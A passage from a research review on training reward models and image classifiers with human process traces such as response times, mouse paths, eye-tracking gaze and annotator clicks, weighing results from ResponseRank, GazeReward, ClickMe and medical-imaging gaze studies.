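The 1 in the formula represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero. It is always ranked last, which pushes both real gaps above zero, so the model still learns which response the rater chose. Gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.42. Swapping them lowers the probability to 0.17 and increases the penalty. The standard preference loss would treat the two cases as equally good, since the model gets both choices right in each. If the rater made only one choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule.

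Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, with 50 training comparisons divided among five groups representing raters of different speeds. ResponseRank matched label-only training with 61–83% of the data. Accuracy improved more when response times tracked preference strength more closely. It rose from 77.7% to 82.1% with noiseless data, but only from 76.3% to 77.7% with times from a drift-diffusion model.

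The scrambled-trace control showed that the method depends on informative times, and that misleading times can lower accuracy more than informative ones raise it. When the researchers shuffled the times, accuracy fell to between 67% and 69%, well below training on labels alone. Pooling all the times without regard to who was fast or slow also did worse than labels alone, at 70–73%.

### Real times on long responses

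Kaufmann and colleagues also tested real response times, using MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. Each pair has four annotations, with the time spent on each one recorded. To limit the effect of reading time, they compared times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length. They trained each version of the reward model 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and responses.

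| Training signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 52.6% |
| Labels and response times | 47.2% |
| Labels and random rankings | 47.7% |
| Labels and raters' own reports of strength | 53.2% |
| Labels and agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random rankings, and both did worse than labels alone. On held-out pairs from MultiPref itself, response times probably helped by reducing overfitting. They raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but random rankings reached 72.2%, and training on labels alone for two passes through the data instead of three reached 74.2%.

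The experiment is an imperfect test of response time, because MultiPref's clock kept running while raters also reported the strength of their preference, judged several separate qualities and justified their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying data from a simpler task. When the ranking method used agreement among raters instead of response time, it reached the final RewardBench 2 score of label-only training with about 30% fewer pairs, which shows that the method can use a good measure of strength. However, measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair, so the total number of human judgments was higher.

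A simpler task would still involve a lot of reading. De Langis and colleagues' raters spent at least 315 milliseconds per word on average, so 50 extra words could add about 16 seconds. In Xing's experiment with bars and angles, average response time differed by only 0.8 seconds between the easiest and hardest choices. A similar effect in a chatbot comparison would be hard to detect because length, vocabulary and interruptions also affect response time.

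The drift-diffusion model treats reading as a separate delay before the decision begins. If the delay is the same for every pair, the order of the response times still reflects the strength of the preferences. With text, the delay varies from pair to pair, and reading and deciding may not be separate stages. Raters' habit of skipping the ends of responses suggests that they often make up their minds while reading. If the two overlap, a developer can't recover the decision time by subtracting reading time from response time.

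### What reading paths add

A reading path shows how a rater spent the time. PreferRead, the dataset from de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking experiment, contains a path for each judgment. The researchers counted a section as read if the rater's cursor stayed in it for at least a second, and as reread if the rater came back to it after visiting another section.

Raters reread the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the one they rejected in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. Raters were no more likely to reread when the two responses had similar meanings, so difficulty telling the options apart doesn't fully explain rereading.

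Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Looping, in which a rater goes back and forth between the two responses, was more common among those who disagreed. About 18% of raters looped. One plausible explanation is that raters go back once to check something and go back repeatedly when they are undecided.

Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The drift-diffusion model predicts a difference in this direction, since people should take longer and agree less when their preferences are weak. But the difference is only 7%, which is too small to identify an unreliable label from reading speed. Raters who disagreed also took slightly longer paths, with an average of 2.56 moves between sections compared with 2.42.

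Raters who agreed read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed read 57%. Raters skipped more words in the responses they rejected (about 22) than in those they chose (16), but de Langis and colleagues found no sign that skimming led to disagreement. This might be because a few lines are often enough to recognize a bad response, or because raters who skip the same ending miss the same mistake and so still agree.

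Agreement is an imperfect measure of quality for the same reason. PreferRead has no correct answers to compare the labels with, and de Langis and colleagues didn't train a model on the traces. They suggest flagging raters who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, and labels that follow unusually fast reading as possibly careless. Such rules need care, because ordinary rereading was associated with more agreement in their results. Giving less weight to every label that followed rereading might undervalue some of the better ones.

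### Checking whether a reviewer looked

Traces might be useful for oversight even if they never improve a reward model. When a person approves a long report or a large change to a program, the approval doesn't show whether they examined it. A trace could show that they scrolled past the evidence in two seconds or never opened the relevant file.

Traces can also reveal things about reviewers' work that they don't notice and so wouldn't report if asked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which developers reviewed code, some of it labeled as written by a language model. Twenty of the 32 developers said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, but overall, developers spent more time looking at the labeled code. This doesn't establish that they found more mistakes, and because many of them distrusted AI-written code, some of the extra time may reflect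 suspicion.

Researchers already use traces to screen crowd workers. Chang and colleagues set minimum thresholds for how much of each worker's gaze fell inside the chatbot's responses and what share of the characters they looked at. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below one of the two thresholds. The researchers also read the summaries that workers wrote after each conversation, and removed 24 workers, far fewer than the thresholds alone would have excluded.

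Response times can also help detect people who hand their work to a chatbot. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), participants in one set of experiments took an average of 28 seconds to respond in complex dialogues and 15 in simple ones. The researchers took this as evidence of real effort, since a chatbot's answers would have arrived quickly in both. They also looked for long answers that appeared faster than a person could type. But an average doesn't show that any particular participant answered unaided, and someone could wait before pasting in a chatbot's answer.

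The usual alternative to traces is to test the verdicts. *Beyond Labels* (2026) mixed in questions with unambiguous answers, excluded anyone who got even one wrong, and then modeled the response times of the rest. An overseer cares whether a reviewer recognizes errors, and planted questions measure this more directly than a trace does, because a reviewer can look at an error without recognizing it. But someone has to know the right answers in advance, which becomes harder as the work gets more difficult.

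All these traces come from people who had little reason to fake them. None of these studies paid raters according to how thorough their traces looked, so how raters would respond to such a rule is a matter of inference. The measures would be easy to satisfy without reading:

- **Coverage.** PreferRead counts a word as read if the cursor rests on it for 160 milliseconds. The average item has 356 words, so a rater could "read" all of it by sweeping the mouse across the text for about a minute.
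- **Rereading.** One second back in a section is enough to count. If raters learned that rereading marks a good label, they could add a visit to their chosen response at almost no cost.
- **Time.** Chang and colleagues required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Someone who finishes early can meet a rule like this by waiting, and a method based on the drift-diffusion model would then mistake a strong preference for a weak one.

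Mouse logs are a weak check on whether someone read a text that is short and unblurred. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long responses, where people have to scroll, but only loosely on short ones. Eye movements are harder to fake, but people can move their eyes over a page while thinking about something else.

Traces are better evidence that a reviewer didn't look than that they understood. If a reviewer approves a file they never opened, the approval is no evidence that the file is sound. If they spent ten minutes on it, an overseer still has to find out whether they would have noticed a problem. Planting errors would help, because when a reviewer misses one, the trace can show whether they never reached it or read it without noticing anything wrong. More time might be enough for a reviewer who never reached the error, but one who read it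 and missed it needs more expertise or better tools.

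## Gaze in reward models and language models

Researchers trained language software on eye movements for years before anyone added them to a reward model. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) describes several ways of doing it. Some projects supplied gaze as an extra input for tagging parts of speech, recognizing names or detecting sarcasm. Others used it to guide a model's attention, as Barrett and colleagues did for text classifiers in 2018 and Sood and colleagues did for paraphrasing and shortening sentences in 2020. Some had a model predict reading times as a side task, and more recent projects reorder the words to follow a reader's path through the sentence. Bondar and colleagues conclude that all these approaches helped and that real and synthetic gaze worked about equally well.

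Gaze suits some of these tasks because eye movements respond directly to what the model has to detect. For example, when readers hit a grammatical error, they pause longer and look back, often at the word that caused the problem. A preference between two chatbot responses is harder to trace to particular words.

### GazeReward

GazeReward, the method that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues developed, gives a reward model synthetic gaze along with the text:

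1. A small gaze predictor estimates how people would read each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt and response. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two predictors. One estimates only total reading time. The other estimates five measures, including the length of the first fixation and the number of fixations.
2. A projector, a small network with about 530,000 parameters, converts these estimates into a vector for each token. The vector has the same length as the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the reward model.
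3. The program combines the gaze vectors with the text. It can concatenate them, which puts the whole sequence of gaze vectors before the text, or add each gaze vector to the embedding of the matching token.
4. The reward model scores the response. Training uses the ordinary preference loss and adjusts the projector and the reward model, while the gaze predictor stays fixed.

Addition requires the two programs to split the text into the same tokens, but they usually don't. For example, one splits "astrophotography" into three tokens and the other into five, so GazeReward adds up the predicted reading time for the whole word and divides it equally among the five. This conversion didn't work for Mistral, one of the three language models that the researchers turned into reward models, so they tested only concatenation on it.

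The training data came from two public datasets of human preferences, OASST1 (6,567 training pairs and 416 test pairs) and HelpSteer2 (5,938 and 364). The models trained on OASST1 were also tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher, with the range across gaze measures and ways of combining them.

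| Test data | Base model | Labels only | With synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9% | 54.9–58.4% |
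| RewardBench | Llama 3 8B | 50.9% | 52.5–58.5% |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 41.2% | 59.9–60.5% |

Average accuracy rose in every setting, but some of the gains are too small to be convincing. Mistral's smallest gain on HelpSteer2 was 1.9 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points between training runs. Fifteen of the 30 comparisons on OASST1 and HelpSteer2 were statistically significant. The test sets are also small, so a three-point gain on OASST1 amounts to about a dozen pairs.

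Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report the improvements as percentages of the original accuracy, which makes them look larger. An increase from 53.3% to 62.4% is 9.1 points, but a relative gain of 17%. The largest relative gain, 47%, was Mistral's on RewardBench, where Mistral without gaze scored only 41.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the weak scores of the models trained without gaze to small base models and small datasets. Gains over models this weak may not carry over to a reward model trained on much more data.

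GazeReward tuned the label-only models as well as the ones with concatenated gaze, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, it didn't include a scrambled-trace control. The method adds parameters to the model, and concatenation also lengthens the input. Either change might improve results even if the gaze data carried no information about human reading.

### Spreading reading time over nearby words

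People take in more than the word they are looking at. When reading English, they pick up information from about 3–4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14–15 letters to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, added this to GazeReward. Their program shares each token's predicted reading time with its neighbors, according to a bell-shaped curve:

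share moved from token j to token i ∝ exp(−(i − j)² / (2σ²))

The width σ has one value for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. Both start at 1, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the reward model. The shares from each token add up to one, so the total reading time stays the same.

With Llama 3 8B and concatenation, the learned widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. In the middle of a long text, these widths would keep about 19% of a token's reading time on that token and move 9% to the left and 72% to the right.

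The comparison model, GazeReward with each reading time left on its own token, already used gaze data. Lee and colleagues didn't report label-only scores, so the ones in this table come from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues.

| Dataset and base model | Combination | Labels only | Gaze on single tokens | Gaze spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Concatenation | 65.9% | 68.4% | 74.7% |
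| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | Concatenation | 65.5% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Addition | 65.9% | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | Addition | 65.5% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | Concatenation | 53.3% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | Concatenation | not available | 65.7% | 74.2% |

Comparing scores between the two papers is risky, especially because Lee and colleagues left out the longest texts. But where both teams trained the same kind of gaze model, their accuracies differ by at most 1.4 points, so the label-only scores are probably a reasonable guide. On OASST1, concatenated gaze seems to add roughly 3 points over labels alone, and spreading it out seems to add another 6.

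The second gain is less clearly due to imitating human vision. Lee and colleagues tried several other curves on OASST1 with Llama 3 8B. A symmetric curve, which human readers don't have, reached 74.2%, almost as good as the asymmetric one. A fixed curve four times as wide on the right as on the left, close to the human ratio, reached only 71.5%. Letting training choose the width mattered more than giving the curve a human shape.

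On HelpSteer2, the learned curve extended further left than right, the reverse of how people read English, but accuracy still went up. Lee and colleagues suspect that HelpSteer2 gave a weaker training signal because most of its prompts have only two responses, so they couldn't pick pairs with a large difference in quality.

The result on UltraFeedback is harder to explain by human attention. The gain there was the largest, at 8.6 points, but UltraFeedback's preference labels come from an AI model, so no human rater's eye movements could have influenced them.

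Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, which seems more likely. Predicted reading times are noisy, and a wrong value on a single token can disrupt training. Averaging over neighboring tokens reduces these errors. Consistent with this, the accuracy of the Llama 3 8B models with concatenated gaze had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across six runs before spreading and 1.3 after.

### What synthetic gaze can add

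All these gains came from gaze that a program computed from the text. This limits what they can show about human supervision. If the predicted gaze is a fixed function of the text, then:

P(choice | text, predicted gaze) = P(choice | text)

An ideal reward model that already had the text would learn nothing from the predicted gaze. Suppose two raters disagree about the same pair of responses because one noticed a factual error that the other skimmed past. GazeReward would give the reward model the same predicted gaze for both raters.

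Synthetic gaze could still help real reward models, which are far from ideal, especially after training on 6,000 pairs. The gaze predictor learned from recordings that the reward model was not trained on. For the predictor that estimates only total reading time, these came from about 70 people. The predictor gives the reward model a rough estimate of which words readers generally spend time on. The reward model might otherwise need many more labels to learn to give those words extra weight.

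*Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) gives a sense of what this prior contains. The paper ran a gaze predictor on prompts from OASST2, another public preference dataset, and averaged its output by part of speech. Verbs scored 0.27, nouns 0.23, and adjectives and adverbs about 0.14. Words such as "the" scored 0.04, and the word "to" scored 0.01. A program that labels parts of speech could reproduce much of this pattern without any eye-tracking data.

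Researchers could find out how much the human recordings contribute by replacing predicted reading times with word lengths or with the output of an untrained predictor. They could also shuffle the reading times among the tokens of each response as another control. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared only models with and without gaze, and Lee and colleagues changed only how the program distributed it.

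### Faster training

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model, or an equally good one with fewer resources. Galliamov and colleagues tested this by training language models with a reward model like GazeReward's and, separately, by using predicted gaze to divide up the reward from an ordinary reward model.

The second idea addresses a weakness in the usual recipe. A reward model gives one score to a whole response, which doesn't show which words earned it. Galliamov and colleagues split the score R among the tokens according to their predicted total reading times, t:

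reward for token i = R × e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + e^(t₂) + … + e^(tₙ))

For example, if a response has three tokens with predicted values of 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 6, the tokens receive about 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0. If the score is −6, the third token receives most of the penalty.

Two language models were trained with reinforcement learning, and the results were measured with a separate reward model not used in training. The quality figures are improvements in that model's score over the starting point.

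| Method | Llama-based model: steps | Llama-based model: quality | Mistral: steps | Mistral: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 41 | 1.09 | 53 | 1.21 |
| Gaze in the reward model | 28 | 1.19 | 29 | 1.10 |
| Gaze divides the reward | 22 | 1.22 | 31 | 1.16 |

Training leveled off about 1.5 to 1.9 times sooner with gaze. The final quality was about the same, with differences that were small compared with the variation between runs. With another training algorithm, the speedup was about 1.3 times.

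This saves computing time but not human labels, because every reward model still learned from preference data in the usual way. The speedup from dividing the reward might not depend on gaze. Galliamov and colleagues mention earlier work in which dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention also sped up training. They compared their own method only with an undivided reward, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicted human attention from the effect of giving feedback on individual tokens.

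### Recorded gaze

Recorded gaze can contain information that isn't in the text, but few researchers have used it to train language models on preferences. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO) to tune a language model to write text with a chosen sentiment. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They concluded that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal, and others have since tried EEG in the same role. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the study's eye-tracking signals as a way to build the preference dataset, and argue that using them to rank texts wastes much of the information in the signals.

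Bondar and colleagues kept more of that information. Their data came from 38 people who had read sentences from 153 pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person saw only one version of each pair. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO to prefer the grammatical sentence, and added a second loss:

gaze loss = cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal vectors for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The g terms are lists of gaze measures, such as the number of fixations and the total time spent, from one reader of each version, and the double bars give the distance between them. If the cosine is 0.9, a pair that people read very differently, with a gaze distance of 2, adds 1.8 to the loss, while a pair with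 a distance of 0.5 adds 0.45. Training therefore pushes the two vectors apart most strongly when the error disrupted reading most.

After training, the model classified single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical without any gaze data. Some test sentences resembled the training sentences, and others came from different kinds of text.

| Training | Accuracy on similar sentences | Accuracy on different sentences |
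|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| Labels only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| Labels and the added loss without gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Labels and recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Training on labels alone made the model worse, probably because it overfit to only 153 pairs. Adding recorded gaze more than made up for this. The third row is a control that keeps the push to separate the sentences but removes the gaze distances. It improves on labels alone, and the gaze distances add another 4 to 6 points. A run with gaze distances taken from the wrong sentence pairs would be a stricter test, since the distances also change the overall size of the loss.

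The sentences in this experiment and their labels came from an existing collection, so the gaze data show how people react to each sentence rather than why a particular rater chose a label. Averaging all the gaze measures across readers lowered accuracy only slightly, to 79.8% and 78.2%, which suggests that most of the value came from reactions that readers shared. A gaze predictor might capture some of those reactions, but only if its training data included people reading similar errors.

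Bondar and colleagues also tried adding synthetic gaze for 30 more sentence pairs. Accuracy was 76.1% on similar sentences and 73.4% on different ones, compared with 76.2% and 73.1% for a model trained on averaged counts of recorded eye movements. This was a weak test of synthetic gaze because it added so little data, and the predictor they used doesn't estimate how long people look at each word.

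Gaze data on chatbot responses is also scarce. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people as they compared pairs of responses from OASST1. All had at least a master's degree and could skip prompts they didn't feel qualified to judge. They rated each response separately and then picked one. Their reading patterns differed between preferred and rejected responses, and matched the attention of language models more closely on the preferred ones.

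With 30 prompts per person, OASST-ETC contains at most 720 judgments, compared with about 3,000 in PreferRead's mouse-tracking data and 6,567 training pairs in GazeReward's version of OASST1. When several people read the same response, OASST-ETC averages their reading measures. Averaging reduces noise but removes the differences between raters that synthetic gaze can't supply. Studying those differences requires the individual recordings, which the researchers have also released.

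The webcam and mouse experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a rater's own trace adds information beyond the text. Reward models that saw only the text predicted workers' choices about 55% of the time, and a much larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so 53% of the time. A simpler model based mostly on mouse and gaze measurements reached 64%. Workers generally spent longer on the response they preferred and read further into it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that recorded gaze also predicts which of two AI-generated images people prefer, and how confident they are.

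The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the pairs they later used for testing. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%, still well above the text-only models. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, since dropping them lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 for gaze.

Predicting raters' choices can be useful because most chatbot users never rate responses. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% do. A prediction also comes with a degree of confidence, which a click lacks. When Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on the workers' actual choices, the responses improved by 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. Training on predictions from mouse data and text measurements, with more weight given to confident predictions,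 improved them by 0.35 points. Predictions that used gaze instead of mouse data improved them by only 0.11 points.

Unlike GazeReward, though, this reward model depends on recorded traces, so each new round of training would require showing the new responses to people.

Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis, in *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, propose a more direct comparison. They plan to record people's eyes while they judge the output of models that handle both images and text, then compare a model trained with real gaze to one trained with synthetic gaze. If real gaze works better, the cause could be what the individual rater noticed or how people in general react to a response, since recordings capture both. Training a third model on the gaze of someone else who judged the same pair of responses would separate these two causes.

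## Human attention maps in image models

Researchers can check what human attention adds more easily in images than in text, because they can see whether a model relied on an object or on its surroundings. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) describes a shortcut like the one that made a model label a cow on sand as a camel. The paper's classifier learned to associate people with the labels "bus" and "horse", then made mistakes because it focused on passengers and riders.

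Researchers hope that a classifier trained to match human attention maps will rely on the horse itself and keep working when the rider or the background changes. Accuracy on a standard test set can't confirm this, because shortcuts that work on the training photos usually work on similar test photos.

### Maps from a game

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, built an online game called ClickMe to collect attention maps without eye trackers. Players saw a photo and the name of the object in it, then brushed the mouse over the parts they thought were most useful for recognizing the object. The photos came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos used to train and test classifiers. The game showed only the brushed parts to a classifier, and players scored points if the classifier recognized the object within seven seconds. The game drew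 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photos. They nearly always brushed over the face when the object was an animal.

Players already knew the answer and chose what to mark, so these maps are not quite process traces. But the marked parts are enough for people to recognize objects. In a separate experiment, people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photo showed an animal, and they reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible, as long as those were the pixels players had painted most.

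Linsley and colleagues then added an attention module to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained it with a loss that compares its attention to the ClickMe maps.

| Network | Classification error | Match to human maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 43.6 |
| With attention module | 53.9% | 64.2 |
| With attention module and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 88.6 |

A match of 100 means the network predicts a player's map as well as other players' maps do. The errors are high because the networks trained on only about 330,000 images. Most of the improvement came from the module, but the maps reduced the error by another 4.6 percentage points. Boxes drawn around the objects helped less than the maps, so showing a network which parts of an object matter seems more useful than showing it where the object is.

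Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same maps to test whether classifiers become more human-like as they become more accurate. They measured each pixel's importance by how much a tiny change to it would affect the network's output, and correlated the resulting map with the ClickMe map. They then divided this correlation by the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means that the network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

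The best of 84 networks scored 38% for matching human attention maps, and networks that classified photos more accurately than it did scored lower. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photos correctly but scored only 22% for matching, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks matched people no better than a single average of all the ClickMe maps, which mostly marks the center of the image.

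Fel and colleagues' training method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes differences between the network's importance map and the human one. It raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, while a fourth became much more human-like but barely more accurate.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test that the loss does not train for. They showed people and networks photos with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and asked whether each contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer used the pixels less efficiently. This is better evidence that the training changed how the network recognizes objects, although a network that relies on the regions people marked has an advantage when only those regions are visible.

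### Clicks that annotators leave behind

People who label images also leave traces without being asked to. In *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), Han, Choe and colleagues repeated the labeling of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos and recorded how workers used the mouse. Workers saw 48 photos at a time and clicked on those that showed a given object, such as a French bulldog. They could click anywhere on a photo, but on the photos where the researchers could check, 82.9% of clicks landed inside the box around the object. Repeating the work with one person per photo cost $24,000, whereas logging the clicks during the original labeling would have cost almost nothing.

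Han and colleagues gave each network a second output that predicts where the worker clicked, and removed it after training. Accuracy rose slightly for all seven networks they tried. The largest transformer gained the most, rising from 81.6% to 82.5%. They also tested the networks on images made by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. On one of these tests, the Background Challenge, the largest transformer improved from 18.1% to 23.9%, but two other networks got worse.

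They also ran a scrambled-trace control, training networks to predict a random point on each photo instead of the click. The table shows accuracy on three tests. ViT-Ti and ViT-S are small vision transformers.

| Test | Network | Labels only | Random points | Real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Ti | 71.8% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet | ViT-S | 74.1% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
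| Objects in unusual positions | ResNet-50 | 31.9% | 31.5% | 33.5% |
| Objects in unusual positions | ViT-Ti | 16.5% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Objects in unusual positions | ViT-S | 18.7% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Background Challenge | ResNet-50 | 26.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Background Challenge | ViT-Ti | 13.6% | 15.3% | 16.1% |
| Background Challenge | ViT-S | 16.7% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

Real clicks did better than random points in eight of the nine rows, so their positions seem to carry useful information. But a comparison with labels alone would have exaggerated their value. For the two transformers, random points produced about half the gain on objects in unusual positions and most of the gain on the Background Challenge. Similarly, on COCO, a dataset of photos with several objects each, a large ResNet's score rose from 73.3 to 74.6 with random points and to 75.4 with real clicks.

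The random points were spread evenly over the photo, while objects in ImageNet tend to be near the center. Some of the remaining advantage of real clicks could therefore come from teaching the network that objects are usually near the middle. Using clicks from other photos as a control would test this.

### Gaze on photos and medical scans

The finding that gaze can halve the number of labels needed comes from an experiment on everyday photos, although Saab and colleagues hoped to use the method on medical scans. They had 6,270 photos of ten kinds of object, with eye movements from five people for each photo. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers and added a loss that compared its attention map with the human attention map. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random photo with the object than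 to a random photo without it.

| Training images | Labels only | Labels and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 (with repeats) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A network trained with gaze data on 2,000 images did almost as well as one trained without it on 4,000. The benefit disappeared at 8,000 images, so gaze reduces the number of images needed only in a middle range. Saab and colleagues also found that gaze helped most with the objects on which the ordinary network did worst, such as cows. Part of this pattern may be chance, because objects on which the ordinary network happened to do badly had more room for improvement.

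The method did not carry over to medical images. Saab, Hooper and colleagues, in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data* (2021), tested it on three tasks: finding collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, any abnormality in chest X-rays, and cancer that has spread to the brain in MRI scans. Radiologists supplied the gaze data for the X-rays. For the MRI scans, the researchers recorded their own gaze after a radiologist trained them. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

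| Training | Collapsed lung | Any abnormality | Brain metastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.5 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Labels and the 2019 attention loss | 78.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| Labels and predicted gaze statistics | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Gaze statistics in place of most labels | 76.6 | 79.0 | 72.9 |

The attention loss lowered the score on all three tasks, including by 13 points on the MRI scans. A similar loss from another team also did worse than labels alone on every task.

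One likely reason is that radiologists spend time looking at healthy tissue to rule things out, so a map of everywhere they looked is a poor guide to the evidence for the diagnosis. *GazeGNN* (2023) adds that search patterns differ between radiologists, and that this variation could make models trained to match gaze less accurate and less robust.

Saab, Hooper and colleagues got better results by ignoring where people looked and using summary statistics instead, such as the total time spent on an image, the number of different regions visited, and the longest time spent in any one region. People visited fewer regions when an image was abnormal, presumably because they stopped to examine what they had found. Training the network to predict one of these statistics as a second output improved the average score on each of the three tasks, though the gain of 0.5 points on general abnormalities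 was well within the margin of error.

The choice of statistic made a large difference. On the MRI scans, predicting gaze concentration raised performance by 2.4 points, while predicting the time spent lowered it by 4.9. A hospital would have to find out which statistic suits each new task.

The last row of the table shows that gaze can also replace most labels. The researchers used a small labeled set to learn how gaze statistics differ between normal and abnormal images, then used those differences to guess the labels of the rest. For collapsed lungs, a network trained this way needed about twice as many images to match one trained on real labels. That could be worthwhile if an eye tracker runs in the background while radiologists work as usual. The method works because gaze reveals the radiologist's verdict, so the result is weak evidence on whether gaze adds anything once the verdict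 is known.

### Gaze in place of outlines

Gaze can save more work when the label itself is slow to make. Training a program to outline tumors or organs normally requires someone to mark the boundary on every image. In *Enjoying Information Dividend*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced these outlines with eye movements. They trained their method, GradTrack, on 900 images of bowel polyps and 789 prostate MRI images. The annotators had training in eye tracking, so the gaze data was not a by-product of diagnosis.

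GradTrack turns the fixations into a map of the region that is almost certainly part of the target. It also uses their order, by training one layer of the network to predict the last half of the gaze path, a later layer the last three quarters, and the final layer all of it. The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and reach 100 when the two are identical.

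| Training signal | Polyps | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gaze map | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Earlier gaze method (GazeMedSeg) | 77.8 | 77.6 |
| GradTrack | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Full outlines, U-Net | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Full outlines, nnU-Net | 88.4 | 82.4 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that GradTrack comes within about one point of U-Net, a standard network trained on full outlines. But GradTrack is built on nnU-Net, a stronger system, so the fairer comparison is with the last row, where the gap is 7.4 points for polyps and 2.2 for the prostate. Using the whole path at every stage lowered the polyp score only from 81.0 to 80.3, so the order of the fixations contributed little.

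A scrambled-trace control matters less here than in the other cases. Without outlines, the network can learn the polyp's location only from gaze, and random gaze could not provide that information.

### Predicted attention, and gaze as an input

In *Teacher-generated spatial-attention labels boost robustness and accuracy of contrastive models* (2023), Yao, Ye and colleagues tried to get the benefit of human attention for all of ImageNet without recording how people viewed its photos. They trained a small model on about 20,000 photos with attention maps from people who had viewed them freely, then used it to predict a map for every ImageNet photo, as an image equivalent of synthetic gaze.

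The maps were tested mainly on contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by teaching it to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same photo. Adding a second output that predicts the attention map raised accuracy from 67.6% to 68.2%. For networks trained on labels, the gain was only about 0.1 points.

The maps made the network only slightly better at recognizing objects, but much better at predicting where people look. On a separate set of photos with eye-tracking data, the correlation between predicted and human attention maps rose from 0.07 to 0.48.

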